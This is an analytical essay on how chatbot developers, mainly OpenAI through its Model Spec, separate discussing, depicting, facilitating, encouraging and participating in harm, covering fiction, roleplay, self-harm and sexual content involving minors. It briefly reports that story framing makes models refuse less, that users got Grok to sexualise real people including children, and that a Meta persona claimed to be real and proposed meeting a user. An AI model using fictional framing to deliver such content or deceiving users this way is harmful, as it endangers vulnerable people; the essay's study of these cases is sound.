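# Fiction, Abuse and Intimacy in AI Chatbots: Where Developers Draw the Line and Whether It Holds

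## What is the difference between describing harm, enabling it and encouraging it?

People use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft novels, ask about illnesses, act out stories and have some company, so conversations can turn to abuse, self-harm, eating disorders and sex. The large developers do not ban these subjects. They usually distinguish between replies that describe a harm and replies that help or urge someone towards it. They let a chatbot explain what an eating disorder is or write a story about a violent marriage, but forbid it to help someone starve or tell that person that starving is admirable.

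The test settles clear cases quickly but works less well when the chatbot is playing a character, the user is fourteen, or a conversation lasts for months.

### How a chatbot comes to follow rules

A chatbot runs on a language model, a system trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next. This training alone doesn't give it rules of conduct, so developers add them in layers, starting with a written policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public document of principles with sample requests and replies. Meta kept its policy private until a copy leaked. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the blogger Willison (2025) cites Reuters' description of it as more than 200 pages long.

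Developers have to train a model to follow a written policy. They show it examples or score its replies, and adjust it so that replies that fit the policy become more likely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that the company trains towards and tests against, and that usually runs up to three months ahead of its current models. The article explains why models miss the target. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it cannot cover every situation that users bring. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A published rule is therefore good evidence of what a company intends, but weaker evidence of what its chatbot will do.

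In addition to training a model, the company places system instructions in the conversation, which users typically do not see. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can add its own. Because these instructions can conflict with each other and with the user's requests, OpenAI ranks them. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. Only OpenAI can change a "system" rule, and it may do so to suit, for instance, the user's age. The app builder's instructions rank below these, followed by the user's, and then by default guidelines that context alone can override. In the October 2025 version of these rules, the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a root rule. The ban on erotica and extreme gore, which had an exception for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, was a system rule, so OpenAI could relax it for some users but not others.

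The last layer is outside the model. Filters check messages, and age prediction uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since October 2025, most recently in an update that regrouped the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation, and was announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The 2025 wording is still a fair guide to how OpenAI reasons, though not to every current sentence. OpenAI still says that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

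### Five things a reply can do

"Describing", "helping" and "urging" are loose words, and they leave out one thing that chatbots do. Five terms cover the ground better.

*Discussing* a harm is talking about what it is, why it happens, what it does to people or where they can find help. *Depicting* is portraying a harmful act or relationship, in fiction or in a factual account, without helping anyone carry it out. *Facilitating*, or enabling, is giving information, plans or practical help that makes a harmful act easier to carry out. *Encouraging* is urging someone to commit the act, or praising or normalising it to someone who might. *Participating* is taking part in the conduct itself, as when a chatbot acts as a young user's romantic partner.

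Here is one subject, disordered eating, taken through all five.

| Act | What the reply contains | Why it counts as that act |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing | A factual explanation of eating disorders, their effects on the body and their treatment | The illness is the topic, and the reader learns nothing that would help in practising it |
| Depicting | A scene in a novel where a daughter conceals her illness at a family dinner, written for its fear and loneliness | The scene portrays the behaviour without usable detail |
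| Facilitating | A plan for eating dangerously little, or for keeping it from parents | The user can act on it |
| Encouraging | Praise for a user who reports having skipped meals | The user has a reason to go on |
| Participating | A character who diets alongside the user, reports its own progress each day and asks for the user's | The chatbot has become a partner in the behaviour |

The factual explanation and the novel scene pass the usual test; the practical plan and the praise fail it. The dieting character is harder to place. It may never offer a technique or a word of approval, and a reviewer who read any single message might find only a fictional person describing a fictional day. Yet the user has acquired a companion in the illness. OpenAI uses the verb itself in its rules for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Under-18 principles of December 2025, which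 cover users aged 13 to 17, tell the model to refuse to "participate in" self-harm, in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, and in efforts to conceal harm. (Roleplay is an exchange in which the chatbot speaks as a character, often to the user as another character.)

A chatbot can participate in harm without portraying it. Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* covers a chatbot persona that told a man it was real and proposed that they meet.

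Facilitation is hard to judge because the same fact can be harmless in one conversation and help someone cause harm in another. OpenAI handles this with two rules. The first applies to the text alone, so the model should not give detailed, actionable steps for dangerous activities, even for an informational or historical purpose. The second depends on what the user has revealed. Once someone signals an illicit purpose, the model should refuse "guidance, instructions, actionable steps, or improvements to user-provided plans", even where it would have given the same information to somebody else. In the Spec's example, a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius gets the figure with a note of caution, but a user who says they want it in order to buy enough explosives is refused. OpenAI reasons that helping after such a statement would amount to endorsing the plan.

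OpenAI wrote that second rule for illicit behaviour, but its self-harm guidance follows similar reasoning, although the user need not state an intention. If a message combines signs of despair with a question about buying an everyday item that could be used for self-harm, the model should respond to the despair and leave the shopping question unanswered. Similarly, ordinary nutritional facts that one person needs for homework become part of a plan for someone who has just written about wanting to starve.

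In ambiguous cases involving possible illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions and comply, provided no other rule forbids the answer. The model must never question users about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. This spares many innocent people an interrogation, but somebody who keeps quiet about a harmful purpose will often get the answer too. That is presumably why OpenAI keeps the stricter, text-only rule for the most dangerous material.

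Encouragement depends on who is being addressed. A character in a novel can praise starvation to another character without the author encouraging anyone, but a chatbot that addresses the same speech to a user who is restricting food has encouraged that user. OpenAI tries to separate sympathy from approval. Under its mental-health guidance, the model should acknowledge a person's feelings while avoiding "normalizing harmful behavior". In one example, a user who hates their body asks how to starve unnoticed. The sample reply accepts the feelings as valid, calls starvation and concealment unhealthy, and offers to look for another way to achieve what the person wants.

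### Why a chatbot is unlike a novel or a social network

Literature has long portrayed abuse and self-destruction, and social networks contain a good deal of both, so readers may reasonably ask why a chatbot should need its own rules.

Part of the answer is that a chatbot writes its words on the spot for one person, based on what that person has just typed. A novel is finished before anyone reads it, every reader gets the same text, and the author usually doesn't know who they are. A social network mostly distributes words that its users wrote.

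A chatbot also adapts to the person using it. Newsroom America describes a new subsection of the October 2026 Spec on how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to infer what a person wants. This is usually convenient, but if someone has spent weeks telling a chatbot about meals and weight, a fictional character's situation could gradually come to resemble their own without anybody asking for it.

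A chatbot can also continue a conversation for months. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root rule against any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In the accompanying example, a user confesses romantic feelings for the chatbot. OpenAI approves a warm reply that claims no special bond, and rejects one in which the chatbot returns the feeling and tells the user that other people could never see them in the same way. The rejected reply would be fine in a romance novel, but it is a problem when a chatbot says it to a lonely person who can answer and will return the next day.

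Long conversations also create a technical problem. OpenAI notes that a ChatGPT conversation can grow longer than the model can process. ChatGPT then shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, so a remark about an illness from the first week may be lost.

Not all of these features increase the danger. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can sometimes notice that its reader is in distress, drop the story and direct them to help. OpenAI's rules require its chatbot to respond supportively even to indirect hints of suicidal feeling. The comparison with literature also fits some uses better than others. When a novelist asks for a draft chapter, edits it and publishes it, the chatbot is much like a writing tool, and the eventual readers get an ordinary book.

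Evelyn Douek, a Stanford legal scholar who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters in August 2025 that she was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of the material that its leaked standards treated as acceptable (*Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, 2025). She distinguished between a platform that allows a user to post troubling content and one that produces such content itself. She said the law had not yet settled the matter, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question" (Dawn, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*).

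The distinction between hosting and producing content is sound, and it removes a defence that social networks have long relied on, that somebody else wrote the words. But it is blurred for chatbots because the user supplies the request and often much of the text. OpenAI's rules account for this by letting the model translate, summarise or correct sensitive material that a user has pasted in, even if it would not be allowed to write that material from scratch, because the user already has it and a translation adds little risk. The model may not add new forbidden content, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. A chatbot is therefore closer to a host when it fixes the grammar of a user's violent scene, but it is a producer when it writes the next scene.

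### What is portrayed, who is asking, and what role the chatbot plays

Arguments about chatbot rules often go wrong because people answer one of these questions and believe they have answered all of them.

Some rules concern only what is portrayed. OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors, for example, applies to every user and to both fiction and nonfiction.

Other rules depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists subjects on which the model should take extra care with teenagers, including body image and disordered eating, self-harm, romantic roleplay, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. When OpenAI launched a separate teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, it tightened the limits on eating disorders again. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the commentator Elgan (2026) read the launch as an admission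 that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to for adults. OpenAI could answer that its stated principle is to give users as much freedom as safety allows, and that adults may want things a developer should withhold from a child. But age is a rough stand-in for vulnerability. The man whom the Meta persona invited to meet was an adult who, according to his wife, was not processing information correctly.

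People most easily overlook the chatbot's own role. CDO Magazine reports that, under OpenAI's rules for teenage users, the model should not play a romantic partner, speak as a character who is being intimate with the user, or take a part in a sexual or violent scene, however mild. These restrictions depend on whether the chatbot speaks as a participant in the scene rather than on how explicit the scene is.

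The family dinner in the table shows how the three differ. An adult novelist asks for the scene, and the chatbot narrates it. If a fifteen-year-old in treatment for anorexia asks instead, the scene could be word for word the same, but the extra care for teenagers now applies. If the novelist then asks the chatbot to play the daughter and talk each evening about what she did not eat, the chatbot has moved from depicting the illness towards taking part in it, even though the user is again an adult and the subject is the same. The fact that libraries lend novels about anorexia is a fair argument for portraying the illness, but whether a chatbot should play the daughter, and for whom, is still open.

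## Does putting a request inside a story change what the answer does?

When a chatbot refuses to give someone a piece of information directly, that person can ask for a story that contains it. Most people who ask for dark stories want only the story, but any information in it still reaches the reader, as it would in a direct answer. Researchers have found that fictional framing can make a model less likely to refuse, so developers have to decide how much that framing should change what a chatbot will write.

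Philosophers argued about what fiction does long before chatbots existed, and the case for giving it special treatment is better than it may look.

### The argument for exempting fiction

People who make the argument usually state two premises and leave out a third:

- A person who writes fiction does not assert what its sentences say.
- Depicting an act is not endorsing it.
- Words about a harmful act do harm only by asserting something or by endorsing the act.

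If all three are true, a story does none of the harm its subject would do in real life, and a chatbot may include in a story anything it would otherwise have to withhold.

The philosopher John Searle defended the claim about assertion in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975). Somebody who says that it is raining is committed to the claim being true, to having some evidence for it, and to believing it. A novelist who writes the same sentence takes on none of these commitments. Searle argues that the novelist pretends to assert, without intending to deceive, and that conventions shared with readers suspend the usual commitments, so nobody accuses a crime writer of lying about an invented murder. But words such as "rain" keep their ordinary meanings in a novel.

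Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) starts from children's games, such as one in which children in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. Facts about the stumps then determine what is true in the game, so a stump behind a bush is a lurking bear even if no child has noticed it. Walton calls such objects props, and he thinks novels, paintings and films are props too. A reader of a murder story is supposed to imagine a murder, not believe that one happened. On this view, depicting an act differs from endorsing it because inviting someone to imagine an act is not recommending it.

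Walton's account of fiction suits chatbots better than Searle's. For Searle, the author's intentions make a text fiction, and it is doubtful that a language model has any. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears. Nobody wrote it, but people could read and enjoy it as a story, and for Walton that use makes it fiction. A machine-written story can therefore be fiction whatever goes on inside the machine. But if fiction depends on how readers use a text, a developer has to consider those readers, which poses a problem for the argument for an exemption.

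### What the argument leaves out

Searle himself thought that some sentences in a novel are real assertions rather than pretended ones. Tolstoy's remark about happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina* is a real claim about families. If Conan Doyle had sent Sherlock Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, readers would say Conan Doyle had made a mistake, even though Holmes never existed.

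If the route is correct, a reader who follows it arrives at Paddington, whether or not Conan Doyle asserted anything. Instructions work because they are accurate and someone can follow them, and this includes dangerous instructions that one character gives another. So the premise that words harm only by asserting or endorsing something is false.

Putting a method in a story gives some protection, because the novelist may have made it up and a cautious reader would not rely on it. Asserting the same information as fact would give the reader a reason to trust it. But the story gives little protection when the reader can check the details elsewhere.

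In the October 2025 text of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) applies similar reasoning to other disguises, treating forbidden content written backwards, in code or in another language as the same content. Stories are not among its examples, and most stories do much more than disguise content. But a recipe recited by a character is closer to a translated recipe than to a description of a cook, because the reader can still follow it.

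The October 2026 version has a related rule that models carrying out tasks on a computer should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when someone describes the task as a simulation. Mowshowitz found it odd that OpenAI mentioned only side effects, since the intended effects are just as real.

The claim that depicting is not endorsing holds up better. It is true, but a depiction can still endorse what it depicts, as when a recruiter writes a pamphlet as a short story. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the Islamic State group. OpenAI rejects a reply that supplies the pamphlet after a disclaimer of the group's views. In another, a user asks to see a piece of extremist propaganda with an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI accepts a slogan quoted with criticism and labelled as propaganda, but rejects the same slogan without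 the criticism. Context can therefore change what a quotation does, but adding a disclaimer to a working pamphlet changes very little.

Stories can also influence people without openly endorsing anything. In experiments by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000), people read short narratives and then answered questions about their beliefs. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story, and labelling it fact or fiction generally made no difference. This makes it doubtful that a fiction label prevents influence. But the stories were printed and the beliefs concerned matters such as how common violence is, so the experiments don't show how strongly a chatbot's story would affect someone who is thinking of self-harm.

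Roleplay gives a fictional character a real person to talk to. Walton separates the world of a novel from the game that a reader plays with it. Anna Karenina belongs to the novel's world and doesn't know that anyone is reading about her. Children who pretend that stumps are bears take part in the game themselves, and so does a chatbot user who plays a part. When a character urges the user to skip dinner, a real person reads the message. Pretending can also involve real actions. A user who joins in a character's diet really goes hungry, just as a child who flees from a stump really runs.

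The argument does justify a narrower exemption. Some speech is objectionable mainly because of what the speaker claims or approves of, and a story can remove that objection. A villain may lie, boast and despise people without making the author a liar or a bigot. OpenAI's lowest-ranked rules allow for this. When a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request by itself overrides the guideline against swearing. Such a request does not override the top-ranked rules. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-ranked text, including its own earlier messages, affect how it interprets higher-ranked principles, so a grim chapter the model has already written does not permit it to write a worse one.

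### Four tests and the cases that defeat them

A developer who rejects a blanket exemption for fiction still needs a way to tell acceptable stories from unacceptable ones. Four tests are worth trying, although each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

One test is whether a reader could use the content outside the story. A reader could follow a character's directions to Paddington, but couldn't make a poison that exists only on an imaginary planet. However, a good deal of valuable fiction is usable. In a novel, a woman preparing to leave a violent husband might copy her documents, open a bank account in her own name and arrange to sleep in a friend's spare room. These steps would also work for a reader in her position, which is a good reason to include them. The test can identify usable content, but someone still has to judge what it would be used for.

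Practical detail seems easier to measure, and OpenAI's rule on dangerous information relies partly on it. The model may give a general overview of an illegal drug and its dangers, but not a recipe with quantities, temperatures or timings. More detail usually makes an answer more useful, but not always. A novel might spend thirty pages on a patient's recovery in hospital from an overdose and offer no help to someone who wanted to take one. A two-line exchange in another book might mention a method that a vulnerable reader had never considered. A limit on the amount of detail would exclude the hospital chapters but allow the two-line exchange.

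A rule can also depend on whom the words address. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that OpenAI's ban on first-person romantic or sexual roleplay with under-18s applies even if the prompt is fictional, historical or educational. This fits Walton's point about games, because the young user would be one of the players. But a story can be aimed at someone without addressing them. Suppose a user asks for a third-person story about a girl with the user's own name, school and troubles, who dies and whose classmates are finally sorry. No character speaks to the user, but the story is aimed at them far more precisely than an adventure game in which "you" are a knight with a sword.

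Last, a developer can check whether the story rewards the harm, for instance by having everyone admire a heroine who starves herself. This is a sensible test for encouragement, but it works badly on irony. In Robert Browning's poem *My Last Duchess* (1842), a duke shows a visitor the portrait of his late wife, lets slip that he had her killed, and moves on to the terms of his next marriage. Nobody in the poem punishes or contradicts him, but readers are appalled because his self-satisfaction reveals his cruelty. A reviewer who checked only whether the wrongdoer suffers would reject Browning's poem, and might accept a novel in which everyone admires the starving heroine until she dies on the last page.

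Usability and detail help to detect facilitation because they affect what a reader could do with the text. Address and reward concern how the text might affect the reader, so they bear on encouragement and participation. A developer needs at least one test of each kind. Otherwise a chatbot could pass with a story that leaves out every method but makes death look attractive, or with a sober cautionary tale full of methods.

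The first thing to check should be whether the story gives usable help with serious harm, because instructions work just as well in a well-written story, and a writer can nearly always cut them and keep the scene. A reader of the family-dinner scene needs to understand that the daughter is hiding something and how hiding it hurts her, but doesn't need a technique they could copy. Address and reward are harder to apply because they require judging the whole story and sometimes the person who asked for it.

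Developers teach models this kind of judgment partly through examples. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Spec was that many of its new examples are overdetermined, meaning that several considerations already support the same answer. Such examples don't help much with difficult cases. The story about the girl with the user's name would be a more useful example than another request for bomb-making instructions.

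### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI considers the kind of content first, then the context. In October 2025, it sorted material its models should not normally generate into three tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | When the model may produce it | What a story changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors, and nothing else | Never, even by transforming text from the user | Nothing |
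| Restricted | Dangerous information, such as detailed steps for harming people, and sensitive personal data | Only by transforming text that the user has supplied | Nothing |
| Sensitive | Material such as erotica and extreme gore | In scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts, or by transforming the user's text | Sometimes a good deal |

OpenAI's restricted tier is consistent with the conclusion about instructions. OpenAI makes no exception for historians in that tier, so it is hard to see why it should make one for novelists.

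The only exception to the restriction is the transformation rule, which covers text the user has pasted in. OpenAI's reasons are that the added risk is low, that ordinary software can already do much of this work, such as translation and spell-checking, and that some people have good reasons to need it, including moderators who have to classify unpleasant posts.

The exception applies only if the user supplies the text itself, because a title or a link would leave the model to retrieve the forbidden material. A worthy purpose, such as research, does not entitle anyone to new restricted material. The exception also covers only information, so the model may not carry out a forbidden action on the grounds that it is "translating" a request.

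This means the model may correct the grammar of a novelist's dangerous passage but not its technical mistakes, which is odd but defensible.

The argument that the user already has the text works well for information but less well for persuasion. If someone pastes in a despairing letter and asks for a more beautiful version, the added beauty may cause the harm. OpenAI addresses this by saying that the exception overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, so the ban on encouraging self-harm still applies.

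In the sensitive tier, a story can make a difference, because OpenAI lists artistic contexts among the exceptions. But in one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests a steamy story about two people on a train, and the approved reply tells it without explicit detail. Asking for a story evidently does not create an artistic context by itself, and the model has to judge how much more is necessary.

The tiers were already in place by early 2025, when Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* listed them among the Spec's key rules. It is less certain whether they survive in the version of 29 October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that OpenAI cut most of the detailed style rules and added principles on social norms and on helping users reach their own decisions. Mowshowitz found the "red line" principles, OpenAI's most basic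 commitments, unchanged. Neither finding settles the question, but both are consistent with an update that kept the substance of the tiers, perhaps in different words.

The three tiers handle usable information better than they handle influence on the reader. A well-written story in which a death solves everybody's problems may contain no instructions, personal data, erotica or gore, so none of the tiers would stop it. For such a story, OpenAI has to rely on its separate rule against encouraging self-harm, which requires the model to judge how the story affects its reader.

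### Sorting the askers or shaping the answer

Another approach is to screen the people who ask. If a developer could identify the few who want help to harm themselves, it could let everyone else have any story they liked. This is difficult even with a good filter, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a chatbot for a story about self-harm, and 100 of them want help harming themselves. A filter catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

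| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking help to harm themselves | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The filter flags 585 people, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are at risk. The general formula for this share is

share at risk = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the proportion of all askers who are at risk), c is the proportion of them that the filter catches, and f is the proportion of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Here that is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or 0.154. The result is low because the 5% error applies to a group 99 times as large as the one the developer is looking for.

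Catching more of the people at risk barely helps. If the filter found 99% of them, the share of flagged people who are at risk would rise only to 17%. Cutting false alarms to 1% would help much more, but slightly over half of the flagged people would still not be at risk. And if only 10 of the 10,000 were at risk, fewer than one in fifty of the people the original filter flagged would be at risk.

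Now suppose the chatbot refuses everyone the filter flags. It turns away 495 people who meant no harm. Many of them would probably be writing about their own past illness or someone they have lost, because their messages would look most like those of people in danger. The 10 people the filter missed get whatever the story contains. A flat refusal may not do much for the other 90 either, since they learn only that the chatbot will not help. When a user in one of OpenAI's examples says they want to shoot someone, OpenAI marks a bare refusal as having "minor issues" and prefers a reply that suggests talking to someone.

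The alternative is to write the story for anyone who asks but leave out the method. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025, when it changed the Spec's refusal style to what it calls "safe completion", in which the model answers as much of a request as it safely can and leaves out the dangerous part. In OpenAI's shoplifting example, a shopkeeper asks which methods to look out for, and the approved reply lists common ones without explaining in detail how to carry them out. That is enough for the shopkeeper, and a thief posing as one would learn rather little. OpenAI admits that some of this information could still help a thief, but considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused.

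Shaping also means the model doesn't have to decide whether a user is telling the truth, as long as the answer is acceptable whoever the user is. Anyone can claim to be a novelist, and the model may not interrogate them about it. OpenAI's rules on politics address the same problem. In one example, a man with two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, and the model should give him general arguments rather than tailored ones. OpenAI explains that if the model complied fully, anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target.

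In the invented example, shaping would withhold methods better than the filter if fewer than 10% of the model's stories for the people at risk contained a usable method. At 2%, two of the 100 would receive one, against ten with the filter. This comparison is a little too favourable to shaping, because people who want the detail are likely to keep asking. A developer who measured the rate across all 10,000 requests could therefore underestimate it for the people at risk.

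The shaped version also has drawbacks for other users. Someone writing a realistic novel about addiction may find it evasive, and will sometimes be right. How serious the drawbacks are depends on what the model removes. Leaving out a recipe follows OpenAI's rules. Replacing a bleak ending with a hopeful one is over-refusal if the user asked for bleakness and no other rule forbids it. Over-refusal means refusing or diluting something the developer's own rules allow.

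Shaping helps little when the danger lies in the story as a whole. The story about the girl with the user's name contains no method to remove, and for some readers, softening its sentences would not make it safer. In such cases the chatbot does need to consider who is asking, and if the conversation hints at suicidal feeling, it should put concern for the user before the story.

A weaker signal can still be useful if a mistake does little harm. Suppose the chatbot wrote all 585 flagged people their stories, left out the methods, and added a sentence asking how they were and saying where to find help. The 90 people at risk would have a chance to talk, and the other 495 would still get their stories, with one sentence they did not need.

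## Why is sexual writing about minors forbidden even in fiction?

When a novelist asks ChatGPT for a violent or erotic scene, the answer depends partly on context, but no context permits a sexual scene involving a child. This is the only material OpenAI puts in the strictest of its three tiers, and the other large developers forbid it too. Most people accept the ban without asking for an argument, but some of the usual reasons for it are weaker than they look.

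### What OpenAI forbids and what it still allows

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, sexual content involving minors "should never be produced by the assistant under any circumstances". OpenAI tells the model not to "introduce, elaborate on, endorse, justify, or offer alternative ways to access" it, and applies this to fictional children as well as real ones. The ban is a root rule, so nobody can relax it in a conversation. OpenAI says it keeps this as the only item in the category of content banned in all circumstances to maximise users' freedom, but that doesn't explain why it bans this content even in fiction.

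The ban still allows the model to discuss the subject in non-graphic educational settings, including sex education, and to handle non-graphic references to rape or abuse when someone describes harm that they or another person suffered. OpenAI wants a factual tone in both cases. A teenager can therefore ask about consent law, and an adult can tell the chatbot about abuse by an uncle and expect a proper reply.

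OpenAI illustrates the rule with a request for a story about sex between a first-year high-school pupil and a maths teacher. The approved reply declines and instead offers a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, without sexual detail. Fiction may therefore be about a teacher's abuse of a pupil, as long as the writing isn't sexual.

The wording clearly allows a sentence stating that the abuse took place and forbids a detailed sexual scene, but it leaves some cases open. A chapter narrated by a child who hears footsteps on the stairs and describes the wallpaper until they go away should be allowed, though an overly cautious model might refuse to write it. OpenAI also applies the same rule to two sixteen-year-olds in a coming-of-age novel as to an abusive adult. The novel can mention that the teenagers slept together but can't portray it in sexual detail.

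The ban almost certainly survived the October 2026 update, because Mowshowitz found no change to the red-line principles, which list the creation of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the severe harms that OpenAI's models must never facilitate. OpenAI has also revised its separate policies for users. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the new version "clarified protections for children and teens".

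### How other developers word it

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all prohibit the sexualisation of children, but they differ in how clearly they extend the prohibition to invented ones.

Anthropic has the most explicit rule. Its September 2025 usage policy bars users from sexualising minors, including in fictional settings and in roleplay with the model. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 makes the prohibition on generating CSAM one of a few hard constraints, which no instruction or argument can override.

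xAI's acceptable use policy simply prohibits the sexualisation or exploitation of children. The company was more specific in system instructions that it published for its Grok chatbot in 2025, which ruled out fictional depictions too. The same instructions placed no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults, even with dark or violent themes, so one of the most permissive large developers draws its line in the same place as OpenAI. The line did not hold for images. Around the turn of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including some children.

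Meta's Community Standards cover "non-real" children with a human likeness, and give art, AI-generated content and fictional characters as examples. But Meta wrote those standards mainly for what people post on its platforms. Its internal rules for chatbots were separate, and their treatment of romance with young users caused a scandal in 2025.

Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation but doesn't mention fiction. It also allows Google to make exceptions to any of its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Google is very unlikely to apply the artistic exception to sexual stories about children, and under its guidelines for the Gemini app, Gemini should not produce anything that sexualises them. But on its own, the general policy leaves Google more discretion than OpenAI leaves itself.

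### The criminal law on written fiction

Legal risk is the most obvious reason for a flat ban. That risk varies by country, because many criminal laws on child abuse material concern pictures rather than text.

In the United States, federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, which excludes written stories. Under *New York v. Ferber* (1982), states may ban sexual images of children even when the images are not legally obscene, because producing them involves abusing a child, but written descriptions keep their constitutional protection unless they are obscene. To prosecute someone over a story, the government must therefore prove under *Miller v. California* (1973) that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, that it describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and that it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

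Prosecutors sometimes win convictions over written stories. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld Thomas Arthur's convictions for publishing stories about the sexual abuse of children on a website he ran that charged for access. Developers are now adding to the pressure for wider laws. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI urges US states to update their child-exploitation statutes so that they remain enforceable when AI systems are involved.

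Canada's Criminal Code directly covers written material that advocates or counsels illegal sexual activity with someone under 18, or whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. Defendants can argue that the material serves a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and poses no undue risk of harm to minors. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law but made an exception for work that a person creates alone and keeps for private use. A story written with a chatbot and stored on a company's servers may not qualify for that exception.

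In 2019, Quebec prosecutors charged the novelist Yvan Godbout over *Hansel et Gretel*, a horror retelling of the fairy tale that includes a passage about a father sexually assaulting his daughter. A judge acquitted Godbout and his publisher in 2020 and held that parts of the law on written material were unconstitutional.

In England and Wales, separate statutes cover indecent photographs of children and drawn or computer-generated images. Text comes under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which treats a work as obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. The Act has a public-good defence that covers literature. In *R v GS* (2012), a case about a private online chat describing the abuse of children, the Court of Appeal decided that sending text to one other person could count as publishing it. That matters for chatbots, whose stories usually have one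 reader. A 2015 law also makes it a crime to possess an item containing advice or guidance on sexually abusing children, which is close to what developers mean by facilitation.

Australia is the strictest of the four in practice. Federal and New South Wales law both define child abuse material to include text that describes a child sexually in a way that reasonable people would find offensive, although courts must weigh literary and artistic merit. In February 2026, a Sydney magistrate found the novelist Lauren Mastrosa guilty of offences over *Daddy's Little Toy*, which she wrote under the name Tori Woods. The heroine is nominally 18, but the magistrate found that the book in effect portrayed sexual activity with a young child. A character's stated age doesn't decide whether a court will treat a text as child abuse material, and it would be a poor test for a chatbot.

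None of these cases involved a chatbot, and the law has not settled whether the user, the developer or both count as the author or publisher of a chatbot's text. A company that operates in all four countries has good reason to avoid the kind of writing for which Arthur was convicted. But each country gives serious literature some protection, and Godbout won his case. The law therefore supports a strict rule but does not require a ban with no exception for art. OpenAI has a separate rule about obeying local law, but it applies this ban even where the story would be legal.

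### Grooming, normalisation and intent

Adults who groom children sometimes show them sexual material to make abuse seem ordinary. A chatbot could make this easier by writing a story about a particular child's interests and favourite characters in seconds. The US government made a similar argument for banning computer-generated images, but the Supreme Court rejected it in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that cartoons, video games and candy can also be misused. This reasoning is persuasive for criminal law, where a conviction can mean years in prison. A developer can reasonably act on a smaller risk, because refusing to write something doesn't send anyone to prison. Still, the risk of grooming is little reason to refuse a chapter that no groomer would want to show a child.

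A second worry is that such stories make sexual interest in children seem normal, or strengthen it in people who already have it. The evidence is thin, partly because nobody could ethically run the decisive experiment. Bryant Paul and Daniel Linz (2008) tested the idea indirectly by showing adults pornography with adult performers who looked under age. Afterwards, participants connected neutral pictures of girls with sex more quickly than a comparison group did, but they didn't become more accepting of child pornography or of sex with children.

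Some people argue the opposite, that fictional material gives those at risk of offending a harmless substitute. Milton Diamond and colleagues (2011) found that reported child sexual abuse fell in the Czech Republic after 1989, when pornography of all kinds, including child pornography, became easy to obtain. But the communist government had also just fallen, and a national crime trend can't show what any individual did after reading or watching something. Neither study tested written stories, let alone stories that a chatbot keeps adapting to one reader's requests, so it would be unwise to base the ban or its repeal on either.

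A stronger reason is that intent is hard to judge. A model can't distinguish a novelist from someone who has learned to sound like one, and anyone who wants sexual material about children has a motive to learn. An artistic exception would also lead to arguments over whether a request was artistic enough, which a flat rule avoids.

By itself, this reason would also justify refusing to help crime writers, whom the model does help even though it can't verify their motives either. The model also still has to judge whether a passage is sexual and whether a character who is supposedly 18 is really written as a child. The reason works only if the forbidden text is seriously bad when the model misjudges, and if honest writers lose fairly little when the model refuses.

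### The gamer's dilemma

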